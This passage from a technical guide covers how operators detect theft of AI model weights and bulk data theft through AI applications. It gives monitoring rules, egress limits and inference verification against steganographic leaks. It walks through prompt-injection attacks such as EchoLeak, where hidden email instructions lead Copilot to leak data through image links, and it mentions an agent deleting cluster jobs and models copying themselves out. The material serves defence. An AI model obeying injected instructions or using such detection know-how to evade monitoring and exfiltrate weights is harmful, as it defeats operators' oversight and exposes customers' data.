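The provider first chooses the group to throttle and a separate set of accounts to watch, then tosses a coin each week to decide whether to throttle the group. Because the weeks are random, events such as exams or a product launch are no more likely to fall when the group is throttled than when it isn't. If the provider throttled the group for a single month instead, such an event could explain a rise in the watched accounts' traffic. Twelve weeks allow 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 schedules, excluding the two in which the group is throttled every week or never. The p-value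 is the share of these schedules that would show at least as large a rise in the watched accounts' traffic as the real schedule does.

In Khilar's simulations, the test at a 1 per cent threshold gave one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. When the throttled group held about half of the campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work. Campaigns that dropped the blocked work went undetected but lost 40 per cent of their throughput. There was also nothing for the test to detect when the throttled group contained the whole campaign.

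Honest teams also move work between accounts, and a simulated team that shared a queue and switched accounts when one slowed down set off the throttling test in 82 to 98 per cent of runs. Khilar estimates that the provider would throttle about 16 to 42 harmless accounts in the suspected group for each campaign it detected, and would slow each one in about half of the 12 weeks. The random delays are a better first test for most providers because they take about an hour and add a fraction of a second to each answer. Throttling makes more sense when a client's pauses hide the effect of the delays and the provider already has enough evidence to justify slowing the group down.

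## Detecting the theft of model weights

Comparing prompts or request times will not reveal the theft of a model's weight files. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's assessment of its own risks, stealing weights becomes more attractive as customer checks and distillation defences make other routes more expensive. The defender's main advantages are that weight files are very large and few people or programs have a reason to read them.

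### Where the weights lie and who reads them

The master copy of a large model usually sits in cloud storage. Build systems convert and package it, and each inference server loads a copy when it starts. Backups and snapshots (copies of a whole disk at one moment) may contain more copies.

| Location | Ordinary readers | Record of a read |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Release jobs and inference servers that are starting up | Storage-access log with the identity, file and time |
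| Build system | Jobs that convert, test or package the model | Job log with the code version and whoever started the job |
| Inference server's disk | The serving program at start-up | The machine's file-access log, if the operator has enabled one |
| Inference server's memory | The serving program, for every answer | Normally none |
| Backups and snapshots | Backup jobs and recovery tests | Cloud audit log of who created, copied or shared a snapshot |
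| Research machines | Fine-tuning and experiments | Storage log of the download, then only the machine's own logs |

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers increasingly confine weights to data centres, but some still keep them on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Once a copy is on a laptop, the storage log can no longer be used to track it.

Matching every read of the weights to a known reason is a better way to detect theft than measuring the volume of reads. If 64 servers each load a 1 TB model during a release, they read 64 TB, and a thief's copy adds less than 2 per cent. The release system records which file it deployed, to which servers and when, so the 64 server starts should produce 64 reads by the serving account. A 65th read, from a build machine, needs an explanation. Research jobs and backups need similar records, or their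 reads will all look suspicious.

An intruder who controls an inference server may be able to copy the weights from its memory without triggering a new read from storage. The operator then has to rely on the server's outbound traffic to detect the theft.

### Egress limits

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out of the network would take about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and about nine days at 10 Mbit/s. Limiting the outbound rate therefore gives the security team time to notice the transfer and stop it.

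In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, one of the company's own protection levels. They included what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before anybody noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped with detection more generally.

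Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the bandwidth controls first among ten notable protections and described the company's weights as "multi-terabyte". Another of the ten protections stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage the company doesn't control. Neither account gives the bandwidth limit.

A text service can work within a low limit. If an average answer takes 2 kB, 10 Mbit/s is enough for about 54 million answers a day, ignoring network overhead. But the limit has to cover all the servers together, because ten thousand servers allowed 1 Mbit/s each could send out different pieces of the model and finish in 13 minutes.

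Large models take longer to steal, but compression reduces this protection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could shrink models 16- to 100-fold with little loss of quality, although the main tests used small models. The sixteenfold figure is relative to two bytes per parameter, so the 1 TB model above would shrink about eightfold, to 125 GB. Transferring it would then take 17 minutes at 1 Gbit/s or 28 hours at 10 Mbit/s. An operator should calculate its outbound data limit from the compressed size.

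### A rule that joins four records

In the rule below, the thresholds are starting points, and "it" is any machine or account that can reach the weights.

```
every 5 minutes, for each machine or account:

    IDENTITY = in the past 7 days, somebody using it
               gained permission to read weights, or
               signed in from an unfamiliar network or device

    READ     = in the past 24 hours, it read a weight file, and
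               no approved deployment, research job or backup
               explains the read

    ARCHIVE  = in the past 24 hours, it created a snapshot, archive
               or other copy larger than 1% of the weights

    EGRESS   = in the past 24 hours, it sent more than 0.1% of the
               weights' size to a destination not seen in 90 days, or
               shared a snapshot or storage folder with an outside account
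```

Sharing counts as egress because the data may move inside the cloud company's network, where the victim's own network logs would not show it.

| Combination | Action |
|---|---|
| READ and EGRESS | Block the transfer immediately |
| ARCHIVE and EGRESS | Block the transfer immediately |
| Weights or a snapshot of them shared with an outside account | Block immediately, without waiting for another signal |
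| IDENTITY and READ | Block further reads until a second employee approves them |
| READ and ARCHIVE | Urgent review |
| IDENTITY and EGRESS | Urgent review |
| IDENTITY and ARCHIVE | Ordinary review |

An alert rule that requires all four records would miss too many thefts. An authorised employee may trigger no unusual identity event, a thief who copies the weights from memory leaves no record of a storage read, and one who sends the files directly creates no archive.

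Immediate blocks make sense for the first three rows because a wrong block only delays somebody's upload, while stolen weights can't be recovered. If 500 machines can reach the weights, and a typical day has two unexplained reads and five large transfers to new destinations, spread at random, a read and a transfer would fall on the same machine within 24 hours of each other about once every 25 days. Legitimate work that involves both, such as sending a model to a new partner, would add more false blocks unless staff registered it first.

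The rule and the egress limit depend on each other. Suppose the logs arrive 15 minutes late and the rule runs every five minutes, so up to 20 minutes pass before a block. At 1 Gbit/s, the whole 125 GB copy would have left by then. At 10 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 13 minutes to reach the 0.1 per cent threshold, and about 2 per cent of the copy would have left before the block.

### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

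A busy service can't set its limit on outgoing data very low. If it sends 500 million answers of 2 kB a day, it has to allow 1 TB out each day, which is the size of the model in this example. An intruder who controls the inference servers could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers (steganography), and an accomplice with a customer account could collect them. The destinations and volumes would look normal, so the four-record rule would probably miss the theft. Filters for odd-looking text catch only crude attempts.

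Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model really wrote the answers. When a model picks its next token, it uses random numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. The check works as follows:

1. A server outside the intruder's control logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model version.
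2. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random and runs them through its own copy of the model. It can check all the tokens of an answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing the answer again.
3. It calculates how likely each token was, given the seed, and flags tokens that are too unlikely.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens fail.

Even an uncompromised server may not reproduce an answer exactly, because tiny rounding differences can change the choice between two closely matched tokens. An intruder can hide data only within this variation. If the checker would accept any of A tokens at a position, that position can hide at most log₂ A bits, which is zero for one token and one for two. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of tokens had a real alternative. A 500-token answer would have about ten such positions, enough to hide roughly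 ten bits if each had two options.

For the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that verification cuts the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper limit on what could leak undetected, and they expect real attacks to be slower still.

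The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1 per cent), but the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. At 1 per cent of tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain five flags on average. At 0.01 per cent, about one such answer in 20 would contain a flag.

The trusted server can check just a sample of answers. If 1 per cent of 500 million daily answers carried hidden data, checking one answer in 5,000 would examine about 1,000 of them a day. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and the log must be tamper-evident. The method also assumes that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as hiding it in the timing of answers.

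Brown and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate how much the delay helps the defender. If the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table uses p = 5 per cent.

| Limit on the thief | Full 1 TB | Chance of success | Compressed to 125 GB | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 99.5% | 17 minutes | 99.9% |
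| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 62% | 28 hours | 94% |
| 5 GB a day, hidden in verified answers | 200 days | 0.004% | 25 days | 28% |

A thief who compresses the weights has a real chance of succeeding even with verification, so operators should treat the 200-day figure as a best case. Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is also a simplification, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a month may be one the defender cannot detect.

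### Adding up weak evidence

Flagging single tokens doesn't tell an operator when to raise an alarm, a decision that Rinberg and colleagues left to each deployment. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, keep a running score instead. It starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor updates it:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

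A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If 10 per cent of answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score doesn't rise on average. If half are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 11 answers.

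The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software match those used for calibration.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models of up to 32 billion parameters. In every test, the alarm caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it never went off on honest traffic. The earlier token rule, set to alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, missed this attacker every time and raised a false alarm on every honest stream.

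An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. For one model, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time, typically after 85 answers. For another, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because that model's normal answers varied more. At 0.030 bits per token, a 500-token answer carries about 15 bits. An attacker would need around 530 billion answers to remove 1 TB, which is nearly three years of the busy service's entire output, but only about 17 answers to remove a 256-bit encryption key. These methods therefore protect weights much better than small secrets.

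### Security levels for model weights

How much protection an operator needs depends on who it expects to attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, introduced a widely used scale for this. The report describes 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

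| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

The four-record rule is suited to around SL3, because a stronger attacker may be able to alter the logs or imitate a normal deployment. Rinberg and colleagues present verification as a step from SL3 to SL4.

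*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March, of requirements for the highest security level. It assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. Systems that use the weights would sit in isolated "weight enclaves", where only approved, signed code can run. Hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave, even if nobody detected the theft. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. The draft suggests saving bandwidth through measures such as removing reasoning text inside the enclave.

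Anthropic places itself well below this level. Its ASL-3 measures protect against most criminals and corporate spies, but not against nation states with novel attack methods. According to the blog post, the August report says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

### Known cases

Few weight thefts are publicly documented, and none of the known cases appears to involve a leading company's closed model. The best-known case is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. A version of the image model Stable Diffusion customised by NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, also leaked. Both sets of weights spread quickly, partly through modified versions.

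The LLaMA case shows that a developer's own logs can't track what happens to a copy of the weights once the developer gives it to somebody. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks as a cheap and reasonably robust defence. These are hidden marks in the weights that help trace a stolen copy, so they are useful only after the theft.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, since a victim might not notice one or might not disclose it. In a related incident, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key for Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, but took no weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and then contained the problem within 90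 minutes.

### Insiders and missing logs

A researcher with permission to read the weights can steal them without triggering IDENTITY, and may have a plausible experiment to explain the READ. Requiring a second employee's approval helps because it creates a record to compare with each read. If the approval covers one file for two hours, reading a different file or reading that file the next day stands out. Approval doesn't help if the researcher copies the approved file to a portable drive, which leaves no network record.

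Anthropic's ASL-3 protections exclude "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition includes many of the employees best placed to steal the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argued that the company's earlier promise to resist corporate espionage must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres it uses. An Anthropic employee replied that the protections did cover partners' staff who could physically reach the machines. A cloud customer's storage logs may not record what the provider's own staff do to the hardware.

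AI agents can be insiders too, and the SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct insider threat. The August report describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive Anthropic computing cluster. Automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who started it, so staff learned of the problem from the deletions. Anthropic believes the deletions were a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

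Some valuable knowledge isn't stored in files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a training technique. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a former engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. Storage logs and egress limits would not detect that kind of theft.

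From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the biological-weapons filters for about 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also switched off the log of what the filters flagged, so nobody noticed the filters were off. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse.

Such gaps are easier to find for weight files, because servers read them a predictable number of times in normal operation. If 64 servers start and the storage log shows no reads, the log has failed or somebody has disabled it. The operator can check this at every release. It can also treat a disabled storage log as an unexplained READ and block any large transfer to a new destination until the log is working again. Network equipment outside the inference servers should measure outbound traffic, since an intruder who controls a server can falsify its records.

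## Detecting bulk data theft through AI applications

Few programs need to read weight files, but an AI application routinely reads customer records. To detect theft of those records, an operator therefore has to look at how many were read, why, and where the data went. Thieves can steal the records in three ways.

| Route | What the thief uses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen integration token | A credential that lets the AI application read another system | Sign-in and query logs of the system it reads |
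| Hostile text | Instructions hidden in an email, document or link that an assistant processes | Retrieval log, answers, and the web requests that follow them |
| Direct copying | Access to the databases behind the application | Database audit and storage-access logs |

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, which stores customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without a password. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories from as early as March 2025, later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected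 organisations.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that the intruder used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The tokens gave access to customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. The intruder first counted the records of each type, then listed 20 recently active users and requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. Afterwards the intruder searched the stolen text for passwords and cloud keys. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

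The intruder deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained. Larsen and colleagues tell victims to check three Salesforce records: activity by the user account that Drift used to connect, sign-ins by the Drift application, and "UniqueQuery" events, which contain the query text.

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline.

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the intruder did |
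|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Signed in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 13th, 19:33 | Examined the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| 14th, 11:09 | Checked the limits on API use |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:23 | Signed in from a new address at a different cloud company |
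| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the support cases |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The export took less than three and a half minutes. A rule that runs every five minutes, on logs that arrive a few minutes late, would have detected it only after it finished. But the reconnaissance began four and a half days earlier, which left time to detect it. It included checking API limits and listing every type of record, which a website chat agent has little reason to do. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, and later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

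### Later thefts with stolen tokens

Thieves used the same method through Gainsight's Salesforce applications in November 2025 and through Klue, a market-intelligence service, in June 2026. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* reports that more than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that the Klue theft had affected them. Microsoft (2026) notes that such activity often looked the same as legitimate use of the integration and didn't produce the usual sign-in anomalies.

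*Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) describes a steady extraction that lasted almost 24 hours and a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the burst could have collected up to two million records. A limit on queries per minute might catch the burst, but a daily total would be better at catching the slow extraction.

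Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that failed requests rose along with successful ones because the intruder's scripts requested tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read. An established integration normally repeats queries that work, so a rise in failures is another clue. Datadog also shows that the choice of log matters, because one Salesforce event type records the caller's network address but not its software, while another records both and shows when the caller requests the next page of results.

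A stolen token can give an attacker access to much more than one database. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate then copied a store of sign-in sessions containing over 2,100 sets of Microsoft tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. This is about one set a minute, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

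Affiliates also used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, so an operator needs to compare activity over minutes, days and weeks. The thefts have continued. In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens.

### Hostile text that makes an assistant send data out

An assistant that reads emails or documents may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in them. This is called indirect prompt injection. The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the path the data would take:

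1. An outsider emails an employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address out without a click.
5. An approved Microsoft service fetches the address and so passes the details to the outsider's server.

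Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in May 2025. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A similar flaw appeared a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes how an attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a link to a genuine Microsoft page. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and wrote what it found into an image address. The browser requested the image before Microsoft's filter had finished checking the answer, and another approved Microsoft service relayed the request. Microsoft fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-42824) too. In August it patched another Copilot flaw that could leak data through a crafted link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

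Researchers found these flaws, but criminals have also used hostile text. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment. The instructions caused the environment to expose its credentials, including working API keys for several AI providers. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

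Attacks like EchoLeak and SearchLeak would leave evidence in several places. The retrieval log shows which documents the assistant read, and the answer contains the image link. If a web proxy (a server that employees' web traffic passes through) can decrypt the traffic, it may record the full address the browser requested. For SearchLeak, the link the employee clicked is also evidence, and Varonis recommends searching such links for web-page code or instructions to the assistant.

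In both attacks, the customer's network log would show only a connection to an approved Microsoft service. The outsider's server would appear in that service's logs, which the customer normally can't see. An alert for new destinations would miss both attacks unless it also checked for a second web address inside the first. The application should log answers before its filters change them, because the final version may no longer contain the link.

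### Encoded strings in outgoing links

Reddy and Gujral recommend checking answers for unapproved domains, unusual length and strings with high entropy, which may be encoded data. Entropy measures how varied the characters in a string are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

Here m is the number of different characters and p₁ to pₘ are their shares of the string. Ordinary English scores about 4 bits per character, and a long string that uses 64 characters equally often scores 6. The score cannot exceed log₂ n for a string of n characters, so a six-digit security code scores at most about 2.6 bits and would not stand out.

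Varonis' demonstration put the title of an email into the address in plain words, without encoding it. A second check could catch this by searching each outgoing link for text that the assistant had just retrieved. Together the two checks cover plain text and long encoded strings, but a short encoded secret could still get past both. Password-reset and file-sharing links also contain long random strings, so an entropy alert needs to account for where the link leads and what the assistant read beforehand.

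Reddy and Gujral compared defences but did not test them in an experiment. They predict that monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would not stop a leak that requires no click from the user. The records would still help an investigator work out what data had been taken.

### Copying the stores directly

An intruder who can reach the databases doesn't need the assistant to steal data. One example of such a database is the store of sign-in sessions in the ShinyHunters case. Conversation logs are also an attractive target because, like Cloudflare's support cases, they can contain passwords and API tokens.

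In normal use, each search of a retrieval store follows a question to the assistant. If an assistant answers 2,000 questions a day and retrieves at most 12 passages for each, it accounts for up to 24,000 passage reads. If the database records 400,000 reads that day, at least 376,000 had some other cause. The operator can find them by looking for reads without a matching request to the model.

An AI application constantly adds to its conversation logs but usually reads back only the conversation in progress. A program that reads thousands of old conversations in order is unusual, unless the operator is running an evaluation or answering a legal request.

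Some intruders copy a data store through its search function. Anthropic describes a hacktivist whose AI agents repeatedly queried an exposed search endpoint on a political campaign platform and took about 140,000 records, some including users' political opinions. Each search might have looked ordinary, but a running count of the distinct records returned to one caller would have kept growing.

An intruder may also export the whole database or copy a backup. The database then has no record of individual reads, so the operator needs the cloud audit log and the storage-access log, which many customers have to turn on themselves.

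### Comparing sessions, customers and destinations

The number of different records returned in a session is a better measure than the number of requests, because one request can return thousands of records and an honest user may open the same record many times. The operator can compare this number with the same user's earlier sessions. But if 5,000 users have four sessions a day each, flagging every session above the user's own 99th percentile would produce about 200 alerts a day even without any theft. Also requiring the count to be at least, say, ten times the user's median would remove many of these alerts.

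Integrations are easier to compare with their own history because they repeat the same work. Microsoft's security software raises alerts when an application connected to Salesforce uses a new network address, reads a new type of record or calls a new endpoint. In the Cloudflare case, the attacker might have met all three conditions within the first two days. A new address alone would have been weak evidence, because the attacker's first one belonged to Amazon's cloud, where many legitimate integrations also run.

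Access to many customers' data is another useful signal. A support worker may open the files of 15 customers in a shift, so a session that covers 400 is worth investigating. A platform such as Salesforce can also compare activity across the companies that use it. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline are on Google's published list for the whole campaign. Each victim saw only its own sign-ins, but the platform could have seen a new address using tokens from many companies. Drift's own servers also used many companies' tokens, so the platform would have to look for an address that had only recently started using them.

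Traffic to a new destination helps reveal theft when the thief has to send the data somewhere. Anthropic found that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates moved data out through consumer cloud storage, private storage servers, Telegram bots and the channels that controlled their malware. They also collected data inside victims' own clouds and downloaded it directly through APIs. A copy inside the victim's cloud has no outside destination at first. An API download goes to the caller's address, which appears in the platform's log but not in the victim's network log.

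### Decoy records

A decoy record describes something that doesn't exist, such as an invented customer, so no employee has a reason to open it. If a thief copies a random fraction f of a database that contains d decoys, the chance of copying at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^d

With 20 decoys, a thief who copies 5 per cent of the records at random has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one decoy. At 10 per cent, the chance rises to 88 per cent, and a full copy always includes all 20. A thief who searches for particular customers may not take any.

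The operator will notice that a decoy was read only if the database logs which records were accessed. If it logs only the query text, an analyst can check whether the query would have returned a decoy. A fake API key in a decoy support case gives the operator a second chance to detect the theft, because the operator can set an alert for any attempt to use the key. This would suit cases like Drift, where the thieves searched the stolen text for credentials.

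An AI assistant searches by meaning, so a realistic decoy could turn up in the answer to a legitimate question. To avoid showing users false information, the application can log the read and then remove the decoy before the model receives the results. Backups and migrations also read every decoy, so the operator has to rule them out before treating a read as theft.

### A theft that only the joined logs reveal

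Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples also has a chat agent on its website. A connector with its own token copies support cases from the customer database into the agent's retrieval store every night. On one night, the logs contain these entries:

| Log | Time (UTC) | Entry | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application jobs | 01:00:00 to 01:04:10 | Sync job J311 copies 84,000 cases in session C18 and succeeds | It runs every night |
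| Database sign-ins | 02:11:05 | The connector's token opens session C19 from 203.0.113.80 | The connector signs in 30 times a day, and its cloud addresses change often |
| Database queries | 02:11:20 | C19 counts the support cases | The sync job does this too |
| Database exports | 02:12:00 to 02:15:30 | C19 exports 84,000 cases | The nightly copy is the same size |
| Database jobs | 02:16:00 | C19 deletes its export job | A script often removes finished jobs |
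| Inference endpoint | 02:00 to 03:00 | The chat agent answers two customers | Nights are quiet |

The four database entries share a session identifier, C19, and show that the session signed in, counted the cases, exported all of them and removed the job within five minutes. The application log has no job for C19. The night's sync had already succeeded in a different session 67 minutes before C19 began, so a retry after a failure is unlikely. The endpoint log shows two conversations, but they do not explain the export because they could not have needed 84,000 cases.

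A thief with the connector's token is now the most likely explanation, though an engineer might have run an unregistered test. The reviewer can ask whoever maintains the connector about session C19 and the address 203.0.113.80.

If the rule looks for a matching job first, when the export begins, it has three and a half minutes to act. By the time of the deletion at 02:16, all the cases have gone. The insurer could avoid this time limit by making the database hold any export of more than 10,000 cases until it receives a valid job number from a separate system.

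### Migrations, backups and fast agents

Large exports are usually harmless. Suppose an operator sees 60 unusually large reads in a month, one of which is a theft. If reviewers receive all 60, precision is under 2 per cent. If approved work explains 90 per cent of the harmless reads and the operator excludes those before review, about six harmless reads remain alongside the theft, and precision rises to about 14 per cent.

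The explanation should come from a change record that staff enter before the work begins. The record should match the account, data, destination, time and expected amount. Suppose the insurer has approved a migration of 84,000 cases to a new database between 22:00 and 02:00. That record explains one copy to the new database, but not a second copy or a copy to another address in the same four hours. If an operator silenced alerts during migrations, thieves could copy data then without anyone being alerted. The account that reads the data also shouldn't be able to create or edit its own change records, because an intruder using that account could then approve the theft.

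Backups are more regular, so the operator can compare each one with the previous run. The same account should read roughly the same amount at the same time and write it to the same place. A restore test is harder to tell from theft because it copies customer data to a new machine, but it should have its own change record.

Speed is a poor signal of theft because legitimate AI agents also read files quickly. A claims manager might ask an agent to find duplicates among this year's claims, and the agent could read 3,000 files in ten minutes, or five a second. The burst in the Klue theft was only about one query a second. Comparing the agent's activity with the manager's own history would also raise a false alarm if the manager has never opened more than 50 files in a day.

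The operator can compare what an agent reads with the task it was given. Reading 3,000 claims makes sense for finding duplicates but not for summarising one claim. Before the agent reads anything, the application should therefore record who started it, the exact instruction and the data it is allowed to use. An explanation the agent writes later is weaker evidence, because hostile text in a file it read could have changed both what it did and how it described the work.

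## Combining signals into alerts

Most of the signals described so far also appear in harmless traffic, and harmless accounts far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to extraction campaigns, and a detector flags accounts whose prompts share an unusual template. It catches 90 per cent of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, the upper limit Anthropic reports for its own classifiers. The operator then has 4,500 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

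Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) made this argument about break-ins on ordinary networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms. More recently, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cited a measurement at one large security centre, where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to real attacks.

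A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose 80 per cent of campaign accounts and 1 per cent of harmless ones take turns with other accounts, as accounts under one dispatcher do. The operator now raises an alert only when an account shows both signals.

| Accounts flagged by | Campaign | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template alone | 4,500 | 10,000 | 31% |
| Both signals, if they are independent | 3,600 | 100 | 97% |
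| Both signals, if they overlap | 3,600 | 2,000 | 64% |

The last row is more realistic. When a company tests the model from several of its own accounts, they all use one template, and the program that distributes the work makes them take turns. We therefore assume in this row that 20 per cent of the harmless accounts with the first signal also have the second, instead of 1 per cent. An operator can measure this overlap by counting how many of the accounts that reviewers cleared after a template alert take turns. In both cases, requiring the second signal also lowers detection from 90 to 72 per cent.

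### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, like the four-record rule for weight theft, lists the signals that must occur together to raise an alert. Someone who knows which combinations are suspicious can write the rule without examples of past attacks, but needs enough ordinary traffic to count the false alarms. A reviewer can see exactly which conditions an account met.

An alert that requires more signals is more reliable but misses more attacks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector of unapproved AI agents on company computers and found that no single kind of evidence covered every type of agent. Network records, for example, were useless for models running locally. Using separate ordinary and urgent alerts, as in the rule for stolen keys, is a sensible compromise.

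Rules miss activity just below their thresholds. A rule that requires five refusals treats an account with four the same as an account with none. Rules also become less effective over time because staff add exceptions to silence false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for a customer's old network could later hide an intruder who rents the same addresses.

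*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared rules with other methods on a simulated cloud company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, including the theft of model weights. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, they found 1 per cent. With a limit of ten, methods that added up weak signals found 11 to 19 percentage points more of the attacks than carefully tuned rules did.

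### Adding up the evidence

A score can add up signals as the account graph adds up shared details. Each signal's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the share of campaign accounts that show the signal divided by the share of harmless accounts that do. For independent signals:

log₁₀(final odds) = log₁₀(starting odds) + log₁₀(ratio 1) + log₁₀(ratio 2) + …

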